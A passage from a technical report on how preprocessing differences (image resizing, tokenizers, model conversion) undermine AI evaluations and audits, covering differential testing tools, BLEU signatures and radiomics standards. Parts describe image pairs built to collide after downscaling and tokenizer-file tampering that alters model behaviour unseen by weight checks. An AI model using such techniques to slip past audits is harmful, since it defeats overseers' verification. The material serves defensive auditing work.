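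The proof requires the tensors to be exactly equal, because some verifier could in principle use even one differing value to tell the images apart. The researchers therefore compared digests, which are short codes computed from data that almost certainly change if the data changes. Their digest covered everything the preprocessing software returned, including pixel values, image layout and tokens. They changed one element in each part to confirm that the digest changed too. The guarantee would still fail if a model received image information that the digest did not cover.

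### How common such pairs are

Cakiroglu and colleagues screened 20 configurations, each combining a released model's bicubic resizing with a stated input and output size. Their method could create pairs in the 17 configurations that shrink the image by a whole-number factor, such as 2 or 3, but not in the three that shrink it by a factor of 1.5 or 2.5.

A shrunken image has fewer pixels than the original, so some pattern of changes to the original always cancels out in the resizer's weighted sums. But an ordinary pixel value can change by at most 255, and in the three exceptions every pattern of the kind the method uses would need larger changes. Other pairs of images may still become identical in those cases, for example only after the resizer rounds its results. Two of the three exceptions also use image sizes other than the model's default, so they may not apply to those models in normal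 use.

The researchers then made 45 pairs for three models. Every pair produced matching digests, and none of 147 control attempts did. For 18 pairs, they could also compare the model's internal scores, which were identical for both images.

Antialiasing is a good defense against the original image-scaling attack, but it does not prevent pairs of different images from becoming identical when downscaled. An averaging filter uses every pixel, but pixels of 50 and 150 have the same average as two pixels of 100. Pillow's box filter allowed such pairs at every reduction for which the researchers could reproduce its arithmetic.

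Cakiroglu and colleagues could make few pairs from natural images. None of 200 benchmark images had a suitable size, so they first resized every image to 896 pixels a side. They then made pairs from 48 of the images, but the marks were clearly legible in only 8, or 4% of the 200. The method also does not work on systems that pass images to the model at their original size. The researchers did not measure how many ordinary mistakes come from details lost in preprocessing.

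A reviewer who labels images at full size could blame a model's reasoning for an error when the model never received the necessary detail. Cakiroglu and colleagues cite an audit that attributed 86.9% of a strong model's errors in visual mathematics to perception. The audit relied on a judge model that could not check what visual information the tested model had received. The figure may be right, but this method cannot distinguish details the model overlooked from details it never received.

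An auditor has to compare the tensors directly, because neither the verifier's accuracy nor its confidence reveals whether they differ. In control tests without any shrinking, accuracy was between 49.75% and 50.28%, about the same as chance, even though the two tensors differed. In one test, a rule that used the verifier's confidence to choose the next step sent all 80 pairs for another look or more reasoning, neither of which could help.

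Strings of text that look identical to a reviewer can produce different tokens. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) found that these invisible differences can change a system's output.

### What a test result applies to

Even when the reviewer and the model see the same input, the test may not reflect how the product performs. Switching only the inference engine changed one model's mathematics score by 16.6 points, and preprocessing face images the way real recognition systems do cut one privacy method's success rate from 54.8% to 24.4%. A score therefore measures the model together with its preprocessing, engine and settings.

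An auditor can safely apply a result to another deployment if both systems give the model the same tensors or tokens and run it in the same way. Otherwise, the conclusion may still hold, depending on the claim and the size of the margin.

Suppose a rule requires an image classifier to reach 75% accuracy. ResNet-50 would pass with its training software, where it scored 76.39%, but fail with the worst resizing method in the same study, which lowered its score by 1.69 points to 74.70%. EfficientNet-B4 scored 83.43% and lost at most 0.93 points, so it would pass with every resizer in the study. An auditor who knows how large these losses usually are can tell which passes depend on the software.

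Comparisons between models are often more reliable than individual scores, since a change in software tends to move all the scores in the same direction. In the published tests, the rankings of image generators and language models mostly stayed the same, but those of face-privacy methods did not, probably because those methods depend on exact pixel values in different ways. For the same reason, a finding that a system resists attacks often doesn't hold with a different resizer, even if ordinary accuracy barely changes.

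In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) applies the same principle to quantization, arguing that "an evaluation is only valid for the artifact it was run on". Developers often evaluate a language model at full precision but release a compressed version. In Ferrara's tests, compressed models still passed standard checks, such as refusing harmful requests, but included unprompted stereotypes in about a quarter of their answers to open-ended questions. Ferrara is less certain that more compression makes a model more biased, because the result depends on which model judges the answers. The tests are therefore stronger evidence that standard checks miss some problems than that compression causes them.

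Ferrara recommends that evaluations name the configuration people will use, but a short label may not be enough to identify it. In the cases Ferrara examined, the labels for numerical precision understated the compression by a factor of 3 to 14. Preprocessing labels such as "bilinear" have the same weakness.

The provider of a hosted model can change the software behind the model's name at any time. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) analyzed 69,600 responses from six OpenAI model names over two months, all to the same prompt with the same settings. Each response included a "system fingerprint", which OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration that produced it. The most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of its responses.

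OpenAI does not document exactly what the fingerprint covers, so the changes are not evidence that preprocessing or the model's behavior changed. An auditor also cannot use it to confirm that a service is still the one that passed the test. OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

Providers have good reasons to update their software, so an audit should not treat every change as a violation. *CertClaim* (2026), which proposes a way to verify the model behind a coding service, reports that existing methods either falsely accuse honest providers after permitted changes or miss models derived from the claimed one. Its method includes the permitted configurations in the claim, then tests whether any of them explains the evidence. For example, a provider could list two tokenizer versions and pass with either one, as long as it used the same one throughout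 the audit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that findings state the conditions under which they are valid and lapse automatically when a key condition no longer holds. An audit of an image classifier could name the resizing library and its version. Such an audit would have lapsed when the developer upgraded to torchvision 0.17, which changed the default for resizing tensors, and the developer would have known to test again. An audit that named only the classifier would still have seemed valid.

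### Files outside the weights

Some auditors inspect a model's files instead of, or as well as, testing its behavior. If they check only the weights, they can miss a change to the tokenizer, because a digest of the weights would still match the original. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, Divyanshu (2026) demonstrated for the security company HiddenLayer that editing a tokenizer file can alter a model's behavior without changing its weights. The tokenizer converts text to tokens and back, so an edit can affect what the model receives, what the user reads and what an agent sends to its tools.

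In *When Tokenizers Drift*, written for the security company Trend Micro, Verma and Zhang altered the tokenizer files of five small language models, and the same text then needed about twice as many tokens. With GPT-2's tokenizer, the English text that fits into 4,000 tokens fell from about 12,500 characters to 5,900. The operator would pay more for each request, and the model would lose access to earlier parts of long conversations. The same thing can happen by accident if an engineer copies a tokenizer from another project.

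Both demonstrations come from companies that sell security products. The demonstrations show that tokenizer files can have these effects, but not how often anyone tampers with them.

Verma and Zhang advise operators to record a digest of every tokenizer file and to block a release if one changes unexpectedly. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also recommends digests and signed files, and counts prompt templates and adapters (small add-on files that modify a model) among the parts that can be compromised. A review of the weights alone leaves out all of these parts.

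A matching digest only means that a file has not changed since someone recorded the digest. If the file was already faulty, it will still match. A library can also misuse a correct file, as Transformers did when it ignored the saved splitting rules of some models derived from Llama 3. Every file would have passed a digest check, so an audit would have had to check the tokens to find the error.

Verma and Zhang also suggest monitoring the average number of tokens per character and raising an alarm if it shifts by more than 10 to 15%. This would catch a doubling but not the line-break error in fastokens, which added one or two tokens to a list of more than 9,000.

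### No known audit failure

A limited search found no published case of an audit that reached a wrong conclusion because of a preprocessing difference. The closest cases involve other changes to a deployed system.

In April 2025, GPT-4o became unusually agreeable. OpenAI attributed this to a training update, which it reversed within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the model kept the same name throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. In December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualized images of minors. Regulators acted, but it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI released to fix the problem. Ristea and Mavroudis do not attribute either case to preprocessing.

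The lack of known cases is weak evidence that audits are safe from this problem. An auditor who saves only the original inputs and the final answers has no record that would expose a preprocessing error, and may report a low score as a weakness of the model. The errors in Gemma 3 and Ollama were found because someone ran the same model in a second engine, which an auditor with access to only one system cannot do.

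### Recording the processed input

Auditors can save the output of the preprocessing instead of trusting that it is correct. For a language model, this output is the token IDs. According to vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, users have been able to request the exact IDs since version 0.10.2, both for the prompt after the chat template and for the answer. The developers added the feature for reinforcement learning, but auditors can use it too. Saving the answer's IDs also helps to expose a tampered tokenizer, because an auditor can decode them with a trusted copy and compare the result with the text the system returned.

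Auditors need to save a record from late enough in the pipeline to capture preprocessing errors. The table lists what they could save and which errors each record would expose.

| What the auditor saves | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Original message or image file | a wrong or damaged test item | everything that preprocessing changes |
| Prompt text after the chat template | wrong role markers, missing messages | tokens that the engine adds later, wrong splits |
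| Token IDs | doubled or missing markers, wrong splits | errors inside the model |
| Image tensor | wrong crop, color order or normalization, lost detail | errors inside the model |
| Digest of the tensor | any difference from a reference | the size and cause of the difference |

*Best Practice* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators. It advises evaluators to keep full logs that include the model's inputs. An evaluator who saved only the prompt text would follow this advice but still miss Ollama's extra token. *Best Practice* does warn that wrong chat templates and engine bugs are hard to detect from overall results.

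To catch such problems, the guidance recommends comparing published scores with results on an exploratory set of two to five items. With five questions, each answer is worth 20 percentage points, so even the 16.6-point gap between engines could go unnoticed. Checking the token IDs of those five prompts would be more informative, because a doubled marker would probably appear in all of them.

Image tensors take more space, but the amount is manageable. LLaVA-1.5, one of the models that Cakiroglu and colleagues tested, receives three color values for each pixel of a 336 by 336 image, or 338,688 values. At four bytes each, that is about 1.35 megabytes per image, or 13.5 gigabytes for an audit of 10,000 images. Cakiroglu and colleagues used 32-byte digests, which would take only 320 kilobytes for all 10,000 images. But a digest also changes when a value differs by a harmless rounding error, so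 an auditor needs at least some of the full tensors to judge whether a mismatch matters.

Software can reverse the normalization and turn a saved tensor back into a picture, which a reviewer can then label instead of the original file. This is the most direct way to give the reviewer and the model the same input. In the averaging example, the reviewer would see a single pixel of 100 and realize that the question can't be answered at that size. A person may still overlook a faint detail in the tensor that a model could use.

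Outside auditors often cannot get these records. According to Microsoft's documentation for Agent-lightning, a framework for training AI agents, OpenAI's public interface reports token counts and probabilities but not token IDs. An auditor could compare the counts with expected ones but would miss any error that leaves the number of tokens unchanged. The provider would have to supply the IDs, which is one practical use for the access to non-public information that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have.

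A log from the audit also records only the preprocessing done during the audit. To confirm that users get the same preprocessing, someone has to run the same test inputs through the deployed system and compare the records. If the provider supplies those records, the auditor has to trust that they are genuine.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes reducing that trust by running the auditor's tests in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove which code it is running. The environment would publish digests of the model's weights and code, and users could later check that their answers come from the audited model. Ristea and Mavroudis also propose this approach, but note that it needs the provider's participation, special hardware and considerable engineering work.

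Such a proof would cover preprocessing only if the tokenizer and the resizing code also ran inside the protected environment. If a phone app shrinks a photograph before uploading it, the proof can show what happened to the smaller copy, but not that it still contains what the user saw.

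## Finding differences by running implementations side by side

An auditor who has saved what a model received still needs something to compare it with. In differential testing, the tester gets this by running a second implementation on the same inputs, then examines every disagreement. The method suits preprocessing because the tester doesn't need to know the correct output in advance. Resizing a photograph to 299 by 299 pixels produces 268,203 values, which are impractical to work out by hand but which a second library can compute in milliseconds.

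### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a developer has trained a classifier with one program and wants to deploy it with another. The developer first chooses test inputs. Most should be ordinary photographs, but some should be awkward cases, such as sideways phone pictures and files with odd dimensions. If the software keeps anything between requests, the inputs must also include sequences of requests, since the line-break error in fastokens appeared only when one request continued another.

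The developer then runs both programs and saves the output after every stage. Comparing only the final labels would miss many differences, because quite different tensors can lead to the same label. ML-EXRAY, a tool Qiu and colleagues built for phone apps, relies on this stage-by-stage comparison.

The next step is to choose a tolerance. Token lists should match exactly, but pixel values often can't. A tolerance of one brightness step would accept the difference between the two JPEG color formulas, which is never more than one step. A tolerance of ten would also accept the difference between the two bicubic constants, which gave 212.5 and 218.75 for the same pixel. A tolerance on the average error can miss large errors in a few pixels. If 1% of an image's pixels are wrong by 100 steps and the rest match, the average error is only one step.

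The developer can now look for the first stage that differs. The table shows what two imaginary programs do to the row of eight pixels from the beginning of this report. One antialiases and uses the ImageNet normalization for red, and the other does neither.

| Stage | Training program | Deployment program | Deployment program, given the training program's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode | 0, 255, 255, 0, ... | 0, 255, 255, 0, ... | same |
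| Resize | 137 | 255 | 255 |
| Normalize | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

Resizing is the first stage that differs. The last column shows a second error, in normalization. Given the correct pixel value of 137, the deployment program returns 0.07 instead of 0.23. From the third column alone, the developer could blame the wrong final value entirely on resizing. Giving each stage the same input keeps an early error from hiding a later one.

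Finally, the developer has to decide which program is wrong. For a finished model, the training software is the reference. If nobody knows how the model was trained, the developer can run labelled images through both programs and see which gives more correct answers, though a small difference in accuracy would not show which program is wrong.

### DeltaNN and its three headline figures

In *DeltaNN*, Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023) applied differential testing to image classifiers converted from one machine-learning framework to another. Conversion rewrites a model's structure and weights in another format, for example so that the model can run on a phone, and ideally leaves its predictions unchanged.

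DeltaNN generates variants of a model by changing the framework, the compiler's optimization settings or the graphics processor. It runs the variants on the same images and compares the labels they predict. When the labels differ, it also compares the weights and the output of each layer.

The researchers converted MobileNetV2, ResNet101 and InceptionV3 between PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras and TFLite (TensorFlow's version for small devices), and tested them on 5,500 ImageNet pictures. Of 36 conversions, 11 crashed, 15 changed some of the predicted labels and 10 changed none. Eleven of the 15 changed more than 35% of the labels. Changing the compiler settings or the graphics processor affected speed but didn't change any labels.

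The group has published several versions of this work, and the headline figures measure different things. *Exploring Effects of Computational Parameter Changes to Image Recognition Systems* (2022) reports differences of up to 57%. A workshop paper from the same year, *Assessing Robustness of Image Recognition Models to Changes in the Computational Environment*, reports up to 37%, and the 2024 revision of *DeltaNN* reports up to 100%.

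| Models compared | Labels that differed (%) | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 from different frameworks, trained separately | up to 57 | *Exploring Effects* |
| MobileNetV2 converted from PyTorch to TFLite, and the official TFLite model | 57 | *Assessing Robustness* |
| ResNet101 before and after conversion from PyTorch to TFLite | 37 | *Assessing Robustness* |
| ResNet101 before and after conversion from TFLite to Keras | 100 | *DeltaNN* |

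Only the 37% and 100% figures measure the effect of converting a model. Separately trained models have different weights, so their outputs differ even when the software works correctly.

The 57% figure is also suspiciously high for that comparison. The paper lists accuracies of 71.3% for the Keras version of MobileNetV2 and 71.9% for TensorFlow's. The two could therefore disagree on at most 28.7 + 28.1 = 56.8% of images, and only if they never failed on the same one. Classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult images, so disagreement should normally be lower. The models probably scored below the listed accuracies on the test images, which come from ImageNet's object-detection collection.

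### Locating and repairing the faults

*DeltaNN* traces the conversion of InceptionV3 from TensorFlow to TFLite in detail. The conversion should have left the weights unchanged, but they differed by 0.0003 on average and by 0.011 at most. When the researchers restored the original weights, every disagreement between the two versions disappeared. This is strong evidence that the changed weights were the cause, because it tests the explanation instead of only finding a plausible difference.

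The group's *Fault Localization for Buggy Deep Learning Framework Conversions in Image Recognition* (2023) covers the same conversion and reports that 240 of the 5,500 images (4.4%) changed labels. The changes were spread unevenly across classes, and the two models disagreed on every image of one dog breed, the Walker hound. A test with a few popular classes could have missed the problem. So could a test with too loose a tolerance, because an average difference of 0.0003 looks like harmless rounding.

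*DeltaNN* attributes the label differences to small changes in the weights, but its evidence is one conversion that altered 4% of labels, which is weak evidence about the cause in conversions that altered 35% or more. The group's next tool, *FetaFix* (2023), points to a different main cause. Louloudakis and colleagues collected types of conversion fault from code repositories and forums. FetaFix checks a converted model for faults in its input, weights, settings and structure, tries a repair for each, and compares the labels with the original model's again.

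FetaFix located 755 faults in 15 faulty model conversions and repaired 462 of them, fixing or improving 14 of the conversions. Preprocessing was the deciding factor in nine. In one case, the converted model silently received images of the wrong size, and 37% of its labels differed from the original model's.

These figures affect how to read the earlier results, because a wrong choice of preprocessing looks just like a conversion fault. A converter usually copies the model but not the code that prepares its images, so the tester has to choose the preprocessing, and a perfectly converted model can still give wrong labels if that choice is wrong. In *DeltaNN*, Louloudakis and colleagues used each framework's recommended preprocessing and listed unsuitable preprocessing among the threats to their results. They had also noticed that the TensorFlow and TFLite models took 299-pixel images instead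 of the usual 224.

Nine of 15 is a high share, but it comes from three older classifiers and a particular set of conversion tools, so the share of preprocessing errors in deployed software generally could be different.

### Comparing the inside of a language model

Stages are harder to compare inside a language model, because an inference engine built for speed divides the calculation differently from the reference implementation. Still, in about half of the 70 resolved errors that Gu and colleagues studied in vLLM and SGLang, developers had compared the engine with another framework by hand.

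Their system, Ekka, automates this work. The tester supplies the faulty engine, a trusted reference (often Hugging Face's Transformers) and a prompt that triggers the error. An AI agent first matches the components of the two programs. It can't rely on names alone, because components with the same name can do different things. In Transformers, RotaryEmbedding calculates values that encode each token's position, while in vLLM it applies them.

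The agent then writes short programs that put the outputs into the same shape. For example, if the reference produces three lists of 1,024, 512 and 512 numbers for each token and vLLM produces one list of 2,048, the program joins the three lists.

To compare the numbers, Ekka has to separate errors from rounding. Engines usually store numbers at low precision, so even correct components differ slightly. Ekka therefore runs the reference at both low and full precision and calculates

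error ratio = ‖engine − full reference‖ / ‖low-precision reference − full reference‖

The double bars mean the overall size of a difference, and Ekka adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose the full-precision reference gives 1.000 and the low-precision one gives 1.004. An engine that gives 0.995 has a ratio of 0.005/0.004 = 1.25, which is normal for rounding error. An engine that gives 1.020 has a ratio of 0.020/0.004 = 5.

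Ekka treats ratios above 1.5 as suspicious. An error carries over into later components, so Ekka looks for the earliest component after which the ratio stays high. A single spike more often means the agent misaligned the outputs. The threshold seems well placed. In each of nine comparisons between correct programs, 99% of components had ratios of 1.41 or less, while the faulty components in nine known errors had ratios from 3.13 to 1,093.75.

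Gu and colleagues tested Ekka on 17 known errors. It identified the faulty component in 80% of single attempts, and it did so at least once in five attempts for 15 of the 17 errors (88%). Ekka could name three suspected components per attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was correct. Each attempt cost about $30.

Ekka succeeded in 84% of attempts on nine of these errors, compared with 60% and 48% for two general coding agents using the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much stronger models are now available, so the absolute rates are probably out of date. Most of Ekka's advantage came from its tools and checks. Gu and colleagues report that when the agent wrote its alignment code in one try, without those tools and checks, it aligned about 7% of components correctly, compared with 88% in the full system.

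The 17 errors were also easier to test than most. The researchers took 12 of them from the 36 errors in the study of 70 that were in the parts of an engine Ekka targets, and added five newer ones. They left out the other 24 because nine involved models too large for their hardware, seven needed other types of processor, four used features that Ekka does not support, and four needed old software or very specific conditions. Ekka is also poorly suited to errors that depend on the timing of simultaneous requests, because these may not recur when the tester repeats the run.

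Ekka also diagnosed four errors that developers had not yet resolved, and the developers confirmed all four. One of these is also among the 17 benchmark errors. Another was the missing beginning token in Gemma 3, which comparing token lists would have revealed with almost no effort.

### Tokenizer tests in llama.cpp and Transformers

Tokenizer outputs should match exactly, with no numerical tolerance to choose, so developers can automate the whole comparison. The llama.cpp script *test-tokenizer-0.sh* encodes a text file with both llama.cpp and Transformers and prints "Tokenization is correct!" if the token lists match.

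A larger script, llama.cpp's *test-tokenizer-random.py*, compares the two programs on 26 tokenizers. One test combines every pair of ASCII characters (unaccented letters, digits, punctuation and control codes) with zero to two spaces in various positions, producing 442,368 texts, some of them repeats. Other tests try every entry in the vocabulary, put different kinds of whitespace around special tokens, or go through Unicode one character at a time. After a mismatch, the script prints the tokens around the first difference. It ends a test early only after both ten encoding errors and ten decoding errors.

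These comparisons have exposed faults. The script lists "edge cases found while debugging", including "½-a" and the Vietnamese name "Cửa Việt". llama.cpp's *tokenizer : BPE fixes (#7530)* extended the random tests and corrected how the program handled punctuation for the Falcon model and whitespace for two DeepSeek models. An earlier set of changes, *llama : more tokenizer fixes (#2810)*, added tests for Falcon and documented a known difference by noting that they did not yet pass on Unicode text.

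The script's developers have disabled its tests that use long random texts, including four with 10,000 texts each. Those tests also use fixed seeds, so rerunning them would produce the same texts.

The remaining tests have two gaps, both recognizable from earlier cases. The script gets its list of characters from Python, so it skips any character newer than Python's Unicode tables. Zhang and Cao's artificial texts had a similar gap, which hid the outdated tables in their software. The script also encodes each text separately, so it would not catch an error that arises between two requests. Debian, a Linux distribution, still included the script in its copy of the llama.cpp source in early 2026.

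Transformers has test files, such as *test tokenization gpt2* and *test tokenization layoutlmv3*, that load a model's slow Python tokenizer together with its fast Rust one so the two can be compared. One early change, *Tokenizers v3.0.0 (#3185)*, made sure that both reported the same error when a program passed them no text. Transformers.js, a JavaScript version of the library, has a script called *generate tests* that runs the Python tokenizers and saves their output as the expected results for its own tests.

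Even so, a developer found 968 published models whose slow and fast tokenizers disagreed, probably because the project tests each type of tokenizer on a few examples, while people upload thousands of models with their own vocabularies and settings. A passing test for GPT-2's tokenizer is weak evidence that the same code will work for a model with different files. Users can run the comparison on their own model, and the documentation for OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models, includes code for doing this with a converted tokenizer. However, its example text, "Test string", is too simple to expose any of the errors described here.

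### When both programs are wrong

Two programs that agree may share an error. In the InceptionV3 conversion, Louloudakis and colleagues ran some images through a third version of the model in ONNX, an exchange format for models. For five images that they list as examples, TFLite and ONNX gave the same wrong label, such as llama for a cottontail rabbit and bee for a black grouse, and only the original TensorFlow model was right. The ONNX version had apparently inherited the altered weights, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer all five times.

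*Exploring Effects* describes a more obvious failure in another classifier, DenseNet121. Its TensorFlow and TFLite versions each gave every image the same label, which was wrong for most of them. If the label was the same in both versions, comparing their labels would show no difference. Louloudakis and colleagues could detect the failure because they knew what was in the pictures.

Programs that share code or a design are likely to share errors. MXNet calls OpenCV to resize images, so comparing their resizing mostly compares OpenCV with itself. The two versions of FID in *ContraGAN* agreed to within 0.004 because both used a fixed-width filter. A comparison is more informative if different people wrote the two programs from scratch, although they can still make the same mistake.

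When programs disagree, comparing their outputs does not show which one is right. llama.cpp's random test labels the Transformers tokenizer "Groundtruth", but the project's developers did not always follow it. They noticed that, for Google's Gemma models, the Transformers tokenizer used a 16-space token even where the vocabulary had a longer one. SentencePiece did not do this, and llama.cpp behaves like SentencePiece. llama.cpp would therefore fail the test on some long runs of spaces. The correct answer depends on which tokenizer Google used to train Gemma.

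### What 10,000 matching results prove

Suppose two tokenizers disagree on a share p of all texts, and a tester draws n texts independently at random. The chance of finding no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence, the tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If two implementations agree on all 10,000 test texts, their disagreement rate is probably below 0.03%. A service that handles a million requests a day could still have up to 300 mismatches daily.

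A test of 10,000 texts has almost no chance of finding very rare errors. At Gigatoken's rate of one mismatch in 75 million texts, only about one such test in 7,500 would find an error. A tester would need about 225 million texts for a 95% chance of finding one.

The limit also applies only to inputs of the kind tested. If 50 of the 10,000 texts are in Khmer, a clean result puts the error rate for Khmer below about 6%, not 0.03%. One of llama.cpp's disabled tests strings together 400 short "words" of random Latin letters and symbols, and 10,000 matches on such texts would be little evidence that the implementations agree on Chinese news articles or Python code.

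The draws also have to be independent. The 279 requests in the fastokens test came from nine sessions and often repeated the same error, so they are closer to nine observations than to 279 for estimating how often errors begin.

A low rate of disagreement on ordinary inputs does not limit what an attacker can do. If two programs disagree on one text in a billion, most users will never encounter the error, but an attacker who knows the text can send it every time. Likewise, a set of 10,000 ordinary photographs would almost certainly not include one that turns into a different picture when shrunk. To find such inputs, testers have to search for them deliberately or study the code, as Quiring and colleagues did for image scaling.

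## Written specifications and reference implementations

Side-by-side testing shows that two programs disagree, but not which one is right. Developers can settle that in advance by describing each preprocessing step in words, declaring the steps in a file that software reads, shipping the preprocessing code with the model, or naming one program whose output counts as correct.

| Remedy | Example | What can still differ |
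|---|---|---|
| Description in words | "bicubic, 299 by 299" in a paper | everything the words leave out |
| Machine-readable file | a tokenizer file, a model manifest | how each library carries out the settings |
| Code shipped with the model | a package that includes the original libraries | results on devices that cannot run the package |
| One program named as correct | clean-fid for image generators, sacreBLEU for translation | versions and options of that program |

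### One program for translation scores

Researchers usually compare translation systems by BLEU, a score that counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the system's one-word to four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, then

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. BP is a penalty for translations that are shorter than the reference.

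A score based on matching words depends on how the program splits text into words. If the reference contains "rich-text" and the system's output contains "rich text", a program that splits words at hyphens finds two matches, while one that keeps hyphenated words whole finds none.

Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one system's translations in twelve language directions, changing only how the output and the reference were prepared. The table shows three of the directions. Moses is a translation toolkit, and WMT is the field's annual conference.

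| Preparation | German to English | English to Russian | English to Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moses word splitter | 31.2 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| Moses, with compounds split | 31.7 | 33.3 | 22.6 |
| WMT's official script | 33.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| Moses, with rare words masked | 31.4 | 33.8 | 25.4 |

Excluding the last row, the gap between the highest and lowest scores for each direction averaged about 1 point over the twelve directions and reached 1.8 for German to English. Post notes that many papers report gains smaller than this for a new method. The official script gave the highest of the scores for German to English but the lowest for English to Russian, so no fixed correction could convert one kind of score into another.

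The last row shows an easy mistake to make. Many systems replaced rare words with a placeholder, and doing the same to the reference creates false matches. Post found no paper that had done this, but an early version of Post's own software preprocessed the reference, which changed scores by half a point.

Papers often left out these details. Post examined seven well-cited papers and could not determine the exact configuration in four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.

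Post's program, sacreBLEU, takes ordinary text from the translation system and splits it into words itself. It also downloads the reference translation, so the user never handles it. With the score, it prints a signature, a short line of codes that records every setting. Post's example records case-sensitive scoring, the English-to-German direction, the use of one reference, the smoothing method, the test set, the word-splitting rule (as "tok.13a") and the program's version. Other settings can matter as much as the splitting rule. In one case, adding a second reference raised a system's score from 22.04 to 25.25.

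*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that authors often left out the sacreBLEU signature. Some compared sacreBLEU scores with scores from other programs, which defeats the tool's purpose. *TensorBLEU* (2025) later described sacreBLEU as the "gold standard" for published scores, but that is one paper's judgment and does not show how many authors now print the signature.

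A standard can also be wrong for a new use. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) applies sacreBLEU to glosses, which are written labels for signs. Some glosses end in an asterisk, which the default rule splits off as a separate word. In the paper's example, three of the seven matches are asterisks, and the score is 25.61 with the default rule and 10.18 with splitting turned off. A signature would show which rule was used, but a reader would need to know that the rule was unsuitable for glosses to recognize the problem.

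### Agreed values for medical images

Medical researchers instead agreed on correct outputs, so each group could keep its own program. Radiomics software takes a scan and computes numbers called features, such as a tumor's average brightness or the coarseness of its texture. Two programs had often given different values for the same image.

*The Image Biomarker Standardization Initiative* (Zwanenburg, Vallières and colleagues, 2020) describes how 25 teams, each with its own software, tried to standardize 174 features. They began with a digital phantom, an artificial image of 80 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that needed no preprocessing. The organizers took the most common submitted value for each feature as a tentative reference and counted how many teams matched it within a tolerance. They returned the results about every four weeks, after which the teams corrected their programs and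 the organizers clarified the written definitions.

The teams later did the same with a CT scan of a lung cancer patient, using five preprocessing configurations. Because they had started with the phantom, they could more easily tell preprocessing errors from errors in the features.

| Test image | Analysis | Values compared | Reference value without a majority (%) | Reference value matched by six or more teams (%) |
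|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom | first, September 2016 | 302 | 48.7 | 7.3 |
| Phantom | last, March 2019 | 487 | 0.4 | 95.1 |
| CT scan | first, April 2017 | 1,075 | 56.7 | 2.8 |
| CT scan | last, March 2019 | 1,347 | 1.5 | 90.6 |

There are more than 174 values because many features have several variants, and the number grew as the organizers added features during the study. The majority column is the better measure of progress because the number of matching teams also depends on how many took part.

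The programs disagreed partly because of differences in interpolation, in how they represented the tumor's outline, and in naming. For example, some reported kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, while others reported excess kurtosis, which is lower by 3.

The most common value can still be wrong, as happened when two converted classifiers gave the same wrong label. For the phantom, the organizers guarded against this by calculating exact values by hand for all features except the shape features. They had no such values for the CT scan.

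Nine teams then computed the features on scans of 51 other patients. Between 164 and 166 of the 174 features, depending on the type of scan, had excellent reproducibility. The organizers had first removed any feature for which a team's program failed to match the reference values. The result therefore shows only that programs that match the reference values also agree on new images.

The written definitions and reference values also seem to be enough for someone starting later to write a program that gives the same results. Yamamoto (2026), in *A Stability Atlas for IBSI Radiomics Features Using Synthetic Digital Phantoms*, reports that an independently written program matched, within the tolerances, all 482 published phantom values it was compared with.

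In a second study, *The Image Biomarker Standardization Initiative*, Whybra, Zwanenburg and colleagues (2024) extended the method to image filters. Fifteen teams established reference images for 33 of 36 filter configurations. In the paper's example of a silent error, a program reads a filter width of 2.0 as voxels instead of millimeters and still returns a plausible image. Developers can now check their software against the reference values on a website.

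The initiative standardized how programs apply a given setting, but not which settings they use, so two compliant programs with different interpolation methods will still give different values. Scanners and hand-drawn tumor outlines add variation that no software standard can remove. *Radiomics and the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI)* (2025) reports that gaps in reproducibility have limited the clinical use of radiomics.

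### Nine options for one resize

A specification has to include many details to define a single resize. For example, the *Resize* operator in ONNX, the exchange format for models, has nine options.

| Option | What it sets | Choices | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| mode | the kernel | nearest, linear, cubic | nearest |
| antialias | whether the kernel widens when shrinking | off, on | off |
| coordinate_transformation_mode | the sampling grid | six formulas | half_pixel (shared center) |
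| cubic_coeff_a | the constant a in the bicubic formula | any number | −0.75 |
| nearest_mode | how to round a position to a pixel | four rules | nearest, with halves rounded down |
| exclude_outside | whether to ignore positions beyond the edge | no, yes | no |
| extrapolation_value | the value beyond the edge, for one grid formula | any number | 0 |
| keep_aspect_ratio_policy | whether to keep the image's proportions | three rules | stretch to fit |
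| axes | which dimensions to resize | any | all |

The user also supplies a target size or a scale, and for one grid formula the region to resize.

Shrinking the row of eight pixels (0, 255, 255, 0, 0, 255, 255, 0) to two shows why so many options are necessary. With linear interpolation and no antialiasing, the default grid gives two white pixels, while the "asymmetric" and "align_corners" grids each give two black ones.

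With antialiasing, the widened kernel extends past the end of the row. Pillow ignores the positions outside the row and outputs 137. By default, ONNX repeats the edge pixel there, which adds more black and gives about 120. To reproduce Pillow's bilinear filter in ONNX, a developer has to change at least three defaults: the mode, antialiasing and edge handling.

### Incomplete and faulty implementations

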